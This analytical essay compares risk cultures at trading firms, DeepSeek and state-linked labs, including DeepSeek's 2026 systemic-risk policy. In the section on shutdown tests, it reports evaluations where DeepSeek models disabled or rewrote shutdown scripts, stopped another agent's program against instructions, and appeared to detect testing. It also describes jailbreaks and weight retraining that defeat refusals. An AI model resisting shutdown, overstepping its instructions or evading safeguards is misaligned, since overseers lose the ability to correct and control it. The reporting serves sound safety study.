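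Quant firms have a strong incentive to avoid trading losses because they can see their profit or loss every day, and a fund's partners often have much of their own wealth in it. But most of the money usually belongs to outside investors. Managers commonly take a share of the profits without repaying a share of the losses, so their caution about their own money only partly protects their clients.

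Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI also reported a formal policy for governing it. The other 51 may have good controls that they didn't describe in their regulatory filings.

### Old code on one server

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

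Knight's order router split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

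In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

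At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When trading began, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

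Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to its order system, so exceeding it didn't stop trading. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the staff watching it had to remember them. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

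Knight already used several standard precautions. It had installed the code in stages, it set position limits for some trading groups, and one group had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much. None of these precautions covered the router. When the market access rule came in, Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's desks had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar gaps elsewhere.

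Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost on the trades. Knight's price check had skipped the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. Brokers have continued to make related mistakes, and *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, still lists firms that exclude some types of order from their price checks.

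Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones. The SEC gives Knight's loss in dollars but describes the effect on everyone else only in general terms.

### Errors that people knew about

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm, managed money for institutions with a computer model that chose investments largely without human involvement. One part of the model rated companies, another measured risk, and an "optimizer" balanced the ratings against the risk to build a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer.

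The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains that the firm's code received some risk figures as decimals and others as percentages, and failed to convert them to the same scale. A risk of 5% might have reached the optimizer as 0.05 instead of 5, a hundred times too small. The optimizer therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as a downturn in one industry. Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the simulations before launch did not reveal the error.

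The mistake left some portfolios with too much in certain industries. Clients complained about poor returns, but during a financial crisis those had plenty of other explanations. An employee found the mistake only in June 2009, when he compared the model with its planned replacement.

An employee wanted to fix the error in the model at once. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator, told those who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it alone until the new version was ready. The employee asked whether the chief investment officer should know, and Rosenberg said no. A London team investigating clients' complaints gradually got closer to finding the error, and in early September some of the staff admitted it to them. Later that month the investment committee approved the repair, though some members didn't know that it was one. In October Rosenberg told the board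 that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

The chief executive found out from an employee in late November. The firm began an internal investigation but didn't tell the SEC until 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived for an inspection. It told clients two weeks later.

AXA Rosenberg had a written policy that required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown in controls that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The SEC put the losses from the error at $216.8 million, across 608 of 1,421 client portfolios. The error had been in use for two years before anyone found it, so the concealment added to the losses but can't have caused all of them. The policy failed largely because Rosenberg led the small group that controlled the model, and nobody in the group had any responsibility for compliance.

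The firm repaid its clients and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC (2011). In a later notice, the SEC (2012) credited a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive. It also said the two cases were its first over errors in a quantitative investment model.

Scaling errors are still easy to miss. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) compared programs that test trading strategies on past prices. One defect they found was a default setting in Backtrader, a free library, that silently divides the user's commission rate by 100. They recommend running the same strategy through several independently written programs. The AXA Rosenberg employee found his firm's error in a similar way, by comparing two versions of the model.

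Two Sigma, a large quant fund manager in New York, took even longer to fix a known weakness. Too many people could change the settings of models that were already trading. The SEC found in January 2025 that employees had recognized the problem by March 2019, but that the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. One researcher made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, so Two Sigma made investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some funds gained and others lost, so the firm's overall results would have shown little sign of the problem.

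Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts harmed and paid $90 million in penalties. Prosecutors later charged the researcher with fraud, alleging that he had changed the models to increase his pay. If he did, the firm had given him both a financial motive to tamper with the models and the ability to do it.

Two Sigma had also required some departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC treated this as a separate violation of its whistleblower rules. Nothing shows that the requirement prolonged the problem with the models, but former employees often know about a firm's unfixed problems and no longer depend on it for a salary. Discouraging them from talking to regulators weakens one of the few outside checks on the firm.

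### Good models in a crowded trade

Between 7 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful quant funds had the worst losses in their history, apparently without any error in their code. Most of the funds held some shares and sold others short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. The American stock market rose on the first two of those days.

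Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, expecting prices to bounce back. The amount it puts into share i on day t is:

w_it = −(1/N) × (R_i,t−1 − R_m,t−1)

N is the number of shares, R_i,t−1 is the share's return on the previous day, and R_m,t−1 is the average return of all the shares that day. A share that did better than average gets a negative weight, meaning the strategy sells it short. The weights add to zero.

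This strategy had become less profitable as more money went into similar ones. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs. To match its 1998 returns, a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1, meaning a combined $8 of shares held and sold short for every dollar of capital. The table shows the strategy's returns over four days at the ordinary leverage of 2 to 1 and at 8 to 1.

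| Date in 2007 | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At the higher leverage, a fund would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. If it had kept its positions the same size all week, it would have finished down less than 2%. Many real funds cut their positions during the fall because they had reached their own loss limits or their lenders' limits, and so missed part of the recovery.

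Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. They illustrate the effect with an arbitrary strategy that buys all the shares with odd identification numbers and sells short all those with even ones. If many funds use this strategy and a big one suddenly closes its positions, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered ones rise, and the other funds all lose money. Some of them reach their loss limits and sell too, which pushes prices further. A loss limit is a sensible precaution for one fund, but it spreads losses when many funds hold the same shares.

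*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), a follow-up that used records of individual trades, found signs that the selling had begun in July. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had also pulled back starting on 8 August, which made prices move more. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo had written that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but by 2008 they thought even those directly involved may not have understood what was going on around them. Both papers rely on indirect evidence and can't establish whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to reduce its risk.

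Crowding was part of the problem, but the funds' models were also flawed. Goldman Sachs' finance chief said his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should practically never happen if the firm's estimate of risk was right. The models estimated future risk from past prices and left out the effect of many similar funds selling at once. A fund could have allowed for crowding in general terms, but it couldn't find out how much its rivals held or how close they were to having to sell, because funds keep their positions secret.

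Even a fund that suspected the danger had a reason to carry on. Khandani and Lo point out that if every fund agreed to borrow less, each would gain by breaking the agreement, because it would report better returns than its rivals. A lab considering a pause on its own has much the same problem. Since 2012, large American hedge fund managers have had to report their borrowing and exposures to the SEC in confidence, so officials can now see some of what the funds can't. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that AI trading agents could also crowd into the same trades if they learn from the same public data. In their simulation, which used invented data, the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. This illustrates how crowding could work, but not how likely it is.

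### Private losses and harm to others

The favourable view of quant finance is that people who work in it learn to respect feedback. Traders make a prediction, decide in advance how much they are willing to lose, put a little money on it, and quickly find out whether they were wrong. A lab that worked like this would release models to a few users first and decide beforehand what would make it withdraw one. But we know about these four cases, like the London Whale, because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such habits work.

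The less favourable view is that trading firms learn to control their own losses and leave regulators to worry about harm to others. How long each problem lasted gives this view some support. Knight's router ran out of control for 45 minutes, AXA Rosenberg's error lasted more than two years, and Two Sigma's weakness went unfixed for more than four. Knight was losing its own money, in amounts too large to blame on bad luck. At the other two firms, clients bore the initial losses, which could pass for ordinary poor performance. However, a router that sends millions of orders is also easier to notice than a wrongly scaled risk figure, whoever is losing the money.

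"Neglect" is also too strong a word for what many of the people involved did. At AXA Rosenberg, one employee wanted to fix the error at once and a senior executive wanted to tell the chief executive. The founder stopped them, though somebody eventually did tell the chief executive. The founder's influence on the firm explains this at least as well as the culture of finance does. Firms in many other industries have hidden faults from their customers, and four cases from one industry can't show that finance is worse.

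I put more weight on the narrower claim that feedback in a trading firm works well for losses that are large, fast and the firm's own. An AI lab has some problems like that, such as a failed training run or a service outage. But if a model helps someone defraud a stranger, the victim may never learn which model was used, and the lab's accounts won't show the loss. A trader's habits would give the lab little reason to notice such cases unless a law, a customer or someone inside the lab made it count them.

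Researchers could test this by comparing how long labs take to fix an outage with how long they take to act on a credible report of misuse. Most labs, whatever their origin, probably fix outages faster. If the habits of finance matter, the gap should be wider at labs that came out of quant funds than at similar labs that didn't.

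## DeepSeek and its hedge-fund parent

High-Flyer's AI models were central to its best-known failure, in 2021. In October 2016 the fund had first traded on the output of a deep-learning model, a program that finds patterns in data through many layers of calculation. By the end of 2017 nearly all its strategies used AI. Liang told an industry audience in 2019 that a quant firm has no fund managers, only servers. He argued that investing by human judgement is an art, whereas a program can search for a best answer.

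High-Flyer's assets passed 100 billion yuan in 2021, when Chinese quant funds together managed more than a trillion. Returns worsened that autumn, and High-Flyer stopped accepting new money in November. Its funds had just suffered their largest fall from a peak when the firm apologized to clients in a public letter on 28 December, writing that it felt deeply guilty.

High-Flyer blamed its models for mistiming trades and for tending to take more risk in volatile markets in search of higher returns, which made the losses worse. The second fault is more serious because any model can mistime a trade, but position limits are supposed to prevent a model from raising its bets as the market gets more volatile. A bank's validator would have tested for this by running the model on prices from earlier volatile periods. High-Flyer may have done so too, but it gave no public account of who checked the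 models or who could overrule them.

High-Flyer's letter was more candid than anything AXA Rosenberg's clients received while that firm's founder was hiding a coding error. But High-Flyer had less to gain from silence, because its clients could see the losses in the value of their holdings, while AXA Rosenberg's clients could not see that a risk figure was wrongly scaled.

In October 2024 High-Flyer told clients that it would close all positions in its market-neutral products, which paired shares with bets against a market index. The firm judged that the likely returns no longer justified the risk, and it stopped charging management fees on the products. So High-Flyer could close something down before it failed outright, which is a useful habit for an AI lab. But like the halt in 2021, the decision concerned losses to the firm and its clients, not harm to outsiders.

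### What passed to DeepSeek

Liang gave his fullest account of the new lab to the Chinese business publication Waves in May 2023. He said the project came mainly from curiosity about artificial general intelligence. He had spoken to venture capitalists, but they wanted products they could sell soon, and he wanted to do research first. He didn't need their money because High-Flyer could fund the lab.

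DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years, so fewer people were in a position to question how it handled risk. A start-up that depends on investors, or on a few large corporate customers, has to explain this when they ask. Nobody has shown that the lack of outside investors reduced DeepSeek's safety work, but it removed one ordinary reason to write a safety framework.

The easiest inheritance to trace from High-Flyer to DeepSeek is computing infrastructure. High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors that DeepSeek researchers described in a 2024 paper. In February 2025 DeepSeek released the code of a storage system still called the Fire-Flyer File System. These tools are better evidence of the fund's engineering than of how it handled risk.

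DeepSeek's way of organizing work is more likely to have been inherited from High-Flyer. Liang said in 2023 that the fund hired for ability over experience, and that its two main salespeople had been new to the business, one having previously exported German machinery. The fund had no written culture, because he thought that anything written down gets in the way of innovation. Managers set an example instead, and their decision in one case became the rule for the next. A year later he described DeepSeek in similar terms, with loose roles and a shared computing cluster.

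The same man describes the same habits at both organizations, which is the closest public evidence comes to showing that a routine moved from the fund to the lab. This matters for safety because unwritten rules can work well in a trading firm, where staff make decisions and see the results every day, but a lab may face its first serious case of biological misuse without any earlier decision to follow. However, many start-ups with no link to finance also dislike written rules.

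Liang's aims seem to have stayed much the same. In the 2024 interview he said chips were a bigger problem than money and predicted AGI within his lifetime. By June 2026 he was telling investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. Neither interview discusses misuse at length. This could reflect Liang's priorities, the interviewer's questions, or both.

### A trading firm's secrecy

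A quant fund has good reason to be secretive, since a trading strategy usually earns less once others copy it. DeepSeek, however, gives its main product away. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and use commercially under the MIT licence. DeepSeek has also published detailed papers on how it trains its models cheaply.

In 2024, Liang defended the open release of DeepSeek's models. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing quickly, so DeepSeek's real protection was what its staff had learned. He regarded open source as more a matter of culture than of business, and thought it earned respect and attracted talented people.

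This contradicts the prediction that a quant fund's lab would disclose less about its methods than similar labs. A supporter of the inheritance view could answer that High-Flyer was never secretive about everything. Before DeepSeek existed, the fund's AI division had released some of its computing tools and a weather-forecasting model, which revealed nothing about its trades. So perhaps DeepSeek inherited a habit of sharing whatever it can release with little harm to itself and guarding the rest. That fits DeepSeek's record of being much less open about its training data and risk tests than about its methods, but it also fits most companies.

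### Safety publications before 2026

DeepSeek's first language-model paper, in January 2024, had a section on safety. A team of 20 people wrote 2,400 test questions about discrimination, violations of other people's rights, trade secrets, illegal conduct and other problems. These categories look a lot like those in the content standard that Chinese regulators issued the following month, and have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

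The technical reports that made DeepSeek famous, on V3 (December 2024) and the reasoning model R1 (January 2025), were mostly about performance and cost. Outsiders did much of the published safety testing. Researchers at Cisco, an American network company, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 and reported that it blocked none of them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later version with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%.

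That same month, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 with much more about safety. The DeepSeek team ran the model on six public safety tests and on its own questions, and described a filter that screens conversations on DeepSeek's service. It rated R1's safety as moderate without the filter, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with it. It also found R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 especially vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*. The wiki calls this DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation, overlooking the much less extensive section in the 2024 paper.

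*Nature*'s news staff reported that the DeepSeek team had added detail on safety in response to peer reviewers. Peer review, an academic practice, therefore contributed to the most informative safety document DeepSeek had yet published, although the lab has no university parent.

DeepSeek may also have done more safety work than it published. According to Digitimes, unnamed sources told the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks without releasing the results, but the account did not include the evaluation's date or scope. If the account is correct, DeepSeek was examining catastrophic risks before it had a public framework.

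### Two tests of the off switch

In the autumn of 2026, two Chinese organizations each reported that a DeepSeek model had interfered with software meant to shut it down. Their main figures, 39% and 40%, are easy to confuse but came from separate tests of different models.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organization whose core members come from Tsinghua, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. It did so in 2% of runs when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A company blog post, Blanco's *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (2026), gives the lower figure as between 2% and 2.56%, from an 87-page report.

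The drop suggests that the model mostly obeys a clear instruction about shutdown but puts finishing its task first without one. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the "drive to finish the job can still override caution". In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail.

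Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and worked through the public interface from 4 to 25 October. DeepSeek released this version on 17 October, so runs before then presumably used older versions.

Concordia AI, another Beijing safety organization, published the second assessment on 25 November. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's workspace contained a script that would switch it off at the end of the task. V4 Pro 0813 disabled the script in 40% of the relevant runs without guardrails (the protections DeepSeek adds to its service) and in 12% with them. In one run without guardrails, it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

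| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Published | October 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Who paid | Not DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Higher rate | 39%, after a shutdown warning | 40%, without guardrails |
| Lower rate | 2%, when told to allow shutdown | 12%, with guardrails |

The lower rates measure different things. Fangcun changed the instructions, while Concordia changed the protections around the model, so the rates don't show that instructions work six times as well as guardrails. Both organizations also found that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of Concordia's unguarded shutdown runs. The percentages therefore show that a model can resist shutdown, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

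Concordia assessed the model for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a real online target on its own. It beat the human baseline on some biological measures. It was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, and people could spot its attempts more easily.

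The model's defences were weaker. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its refusals, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. As Le Monde Informatique points out in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), this is a problem for companies that prefer to host their own models.

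Concordia had agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the conclusions. Those terms meet part of what bank supervisors call effective challenge. But the findings came out more than three months after DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights on 13 August, and released weights cannot be recalled. A bank's validator normally reports before the traders start using a model. Concordia also worked through an interface, without examining the model's internals. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, which is a more powerful attack than a clever prompt.

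### The policy of 3 December

A week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the policy's stated purpose is to identify, measure and reduce such risks throughout a model's life. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission.

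凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) describes three kinds of evaluation: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the protections work. According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to, and adds that the danger depends on the resources a model can use and where people run it.

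DeepSeek assesses its hosted service (the website and API) separately from open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that approval for one doesn't carry over to the other, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers aren't included with the weights. The company must therefore test the model in all four areas without those filters before it releases any weights.

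DeepSeek then sorts the model into tiers separately for each risk, since a model that is average overall might be among the best at hacking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
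| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, a look at releasing in stages, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Written evidence of a safety margin below the red line, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek commits not to exceed, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after protective measures. Suppose a new model finds software flaws as well as the best open-weight model, but not as well as the best closed one, and is weaker in the other three areas. It would be rated L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. DeepSeek could offer it on the website immediately while withholding the weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can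 pause the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous capability.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee can also invite outside experts. Future model cards (the information sheets that accompany a release) must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it chose to publish. Only ChinaTechNews reports that safety evaluation teams must also be independent of the teams that manage releases.

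### How much the policy would stop

V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been rated L1 in every area, since Concordia found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could then have released the weights without the committee's approval, even though the model disabled its off switch in 40% of unguarded runs. That behavior could still have counted against the model in the ordinary safety assessment, but the coverage of the policy includes no pass mark for that assessment.

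L3 may seldom apply, since CAISI estimated in April 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. But the gap can be much smaller in a particular skill. In September, V4.1-Flash narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and computer tasks, as Peng reported in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026). This variation between skills is a good reason to set tiers by risk area.

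The larger weakness is that DeepSeek compares each model with other companies' models, so its standard falls whenever a rival releases something more dangerous. This approach is sensible in that keeping back a weaker model protects almost nobody if people can already download a stronger one. DeepSeek also counts the benefits of openness, such as letting security teams run a model on their own computers to find flaws. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them.

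DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins, so outsiders may learn that an L3 model had an adequate margin without learning how large it was. The committee's membership is also a concern, because product and operations staff have an interest in launching and everyone on it except invited experts works for a company that Liang controls. 刘 doubts more generally whether companies will follow such rules strictly when safety and profit conflict.

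### Looking for finance in the policy

The best argument that DeepSeek inherited its safety practices from its parent begins with their resemblance to practices in finance. DeepSeek rates a model against reference models, much as a fund compares its returns with an index. It aims to keep a margin below a limit, and it reportedly separates evaluators from the people who release models, as a bank separates validators from developers. A headline in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) refers to three "lines of defence", though the phrase seems to mean the three tiers rather than the system that banks use.

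No known person or rule connects any of these features to High-Flyer. The separation of teams is the most promising link, but the evidence for it comes from one outlet, and no public evidence indicates that the fund separated its own validators from its traders. DeepSeek could have found the idea in any general guide to risk management.

Other origins are much easier to document. ChinaTechNews reports that the red lines refer to a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, which had just finished assessing DeepSeek's model. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the most powerful models, and DeepSeek's four areas match those in the EU code, although the term was used in banking long before AI. The ethics committee has a model in Chinese rules, in force since December 2023, that require institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research to have such a committee with at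 least seven members. Those rules also call for outside members, whereas DeepSeek plans to invite outsiders only when it needs them.

The pressures on DeepSeek had also changed a lot by December. Griessel names the battery maker CATL among the backers of its latest round. Peng reports that the company had hired four underwriters to prepare a Shanghai listing at a value of about 500 billion yuan. Preparing to sell shares to the public gives DeepSeek good reason to put its controls in writing. Yicai, the financial news outlet that 刘 writes for, counted 31 investors in November and reported that Liang still had control.

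Beijing had also proposed export controls on AI in October. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the government was showing it could cut off the supply of open models but had not yet done so. DeepSeek may have hoped that publishing its own conditions for open weights would make such a ban look unnecessary. Several Chinese rivals had announced limits on dangerous capabilities in the previous six weeks, so DeepSeek's policy isn't distinctive either. The policy is only days old, so nobody can tell whether DeepSeek will keep it if any of these pressures change.

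So the policy fails all three parts of the test for inheritance. But law and competition may not fully explain it either. No known rule required DeepSeek to pay for Concordia's assessment or to accept having no veto over the results, and a company worried only about its listing might have preferred a less public review. Liang may have decided that the models had become capable enough to need an assessment. If so, his judgement matters more than the fund's habits, though he shaped those too.

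DeepSeek's loose, unwritten way of working is more plausibly inherited from the hedge fund than anything in its policy. Both organizations work this way, and Liang links the two. This informality could help explain why DeepSeek went more than three years without a published safety framework, although Alibaba and Z.ai lacked one too. It may not last much longer, because a committee must now approve some of the releases that Liang once preferred to guide by example.

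## Labs founded by governments

The director of a state lab spends money that officials set aside for a purpose, and those officials will want to see results, whereas DeepSeek's founder could spend his fund's profits on whatever interested him. A state lab might inherit a sense of public mission and a habit of asking permission from its government, but also secrecy and tight control over its products' output about the country.

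A state lab has less need for revenue, so it can hold back a model for another month of testing. However, governments often set up AI labs to raise the country's standing, and a late or overly cautious model doesn't do that. National pride could therefore lead a lab to rush as much as a sales target would.

NASA has the best-documented risk culture of any state institution. It is far larger and older than any AI lab, but two official inquiries, 17 years apart, examined its worst shuttle accidents in detail.

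### NASA's two shuttle disasters

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come back each time, and engineers and managers kept finding technical reasons to accept a little more damage. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

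The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that people gradually came to treat an anomaly as normal. Poor communication between layers of the agency, which Vaughan called "structural secrecy", made it worse. Unlike AXA Rosenberg's founder, who deliberately hid an error, NASA staff didn't have to hide anything. They discussed the O-rings and wrote down their reasons for flying.

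NASA reorganized its safety work after Challenger, but a similar failure followed with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam may have come off on every mission. It had come off the left bipod ramp on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In January 2003 a piece from that ramp hit Columbia's left wing. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide for chemical engineers, notes that staff discovered the strike on launch video on the second day of the mission, but nobody could convince the programme's managers that it was dangerous. NASA made no formal effort to find out whether the shuttle was sound. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven.

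Associated Press' *NASA culture at fault* reports that investigators concluded the agency's attitude to safety had barely improved since 1986. NASA had safety staff whose job was to provide "checks and balances", much like a bank's second line of defence, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had not spoken up about the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Vaughan points out that the Challenger and Columbia accidents both developed over years, so NASA had plenty of time to step in.

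NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents are good evidence that a risk culture can outlast a disaster, although some of that evidence comes from one person. Diane Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia investigation board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter doesn't independently confirm her theory that organizations come to treat warning signs as normal. Private firms also get used to warning signs. Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket motors, was a company, and JPMorgan's investment office repeatedly breached its risk limits during the London Whale affair.

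NASA had no shareholders, but it still had to keep to a schedule and satisfy politicians, and pressure from politicians is more particular to a state organization. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the White House and Congress had to accept responsibility too, because NASA hadn't created all the constraints it worked under. The board also doubted that both had given the agency enough money and support to fly the shuttle as safely as possible.

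### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. Its "red lines" are outcomes the lab considers intolerable, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings based on realistic scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. To draw the yellow lines, evaluators consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

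One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the framework pairs this line with standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. A model's ability to find the mistake in a failed experiment may be harmless inside a hospital's own system, but it might cross the yellow line on a public website, where anyone planning an attack could use it.

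*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab's first evaluation report, describes the three zones into which the lines divide models. A green model is suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control. The lab tested 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers and put none in the red zone.

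| Risk area | Where the 18 models fell in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | The lab could not rule out yellow for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

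AI45Lab's F1.5, from February 2026, is a new set of evaluations that still relies on version 1.0 of the lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, although the project's website lists F1.5 as the current version.

Political content is not among the seven areas. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that a state lab would worry most about embarrassing the government, because Chinese law already requires developers to test for forbidden content, and the lab could do that separately. Singer and colleagues report that evaluations at China's state-backed institutes cover outputs ranging from those that might harm the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals.

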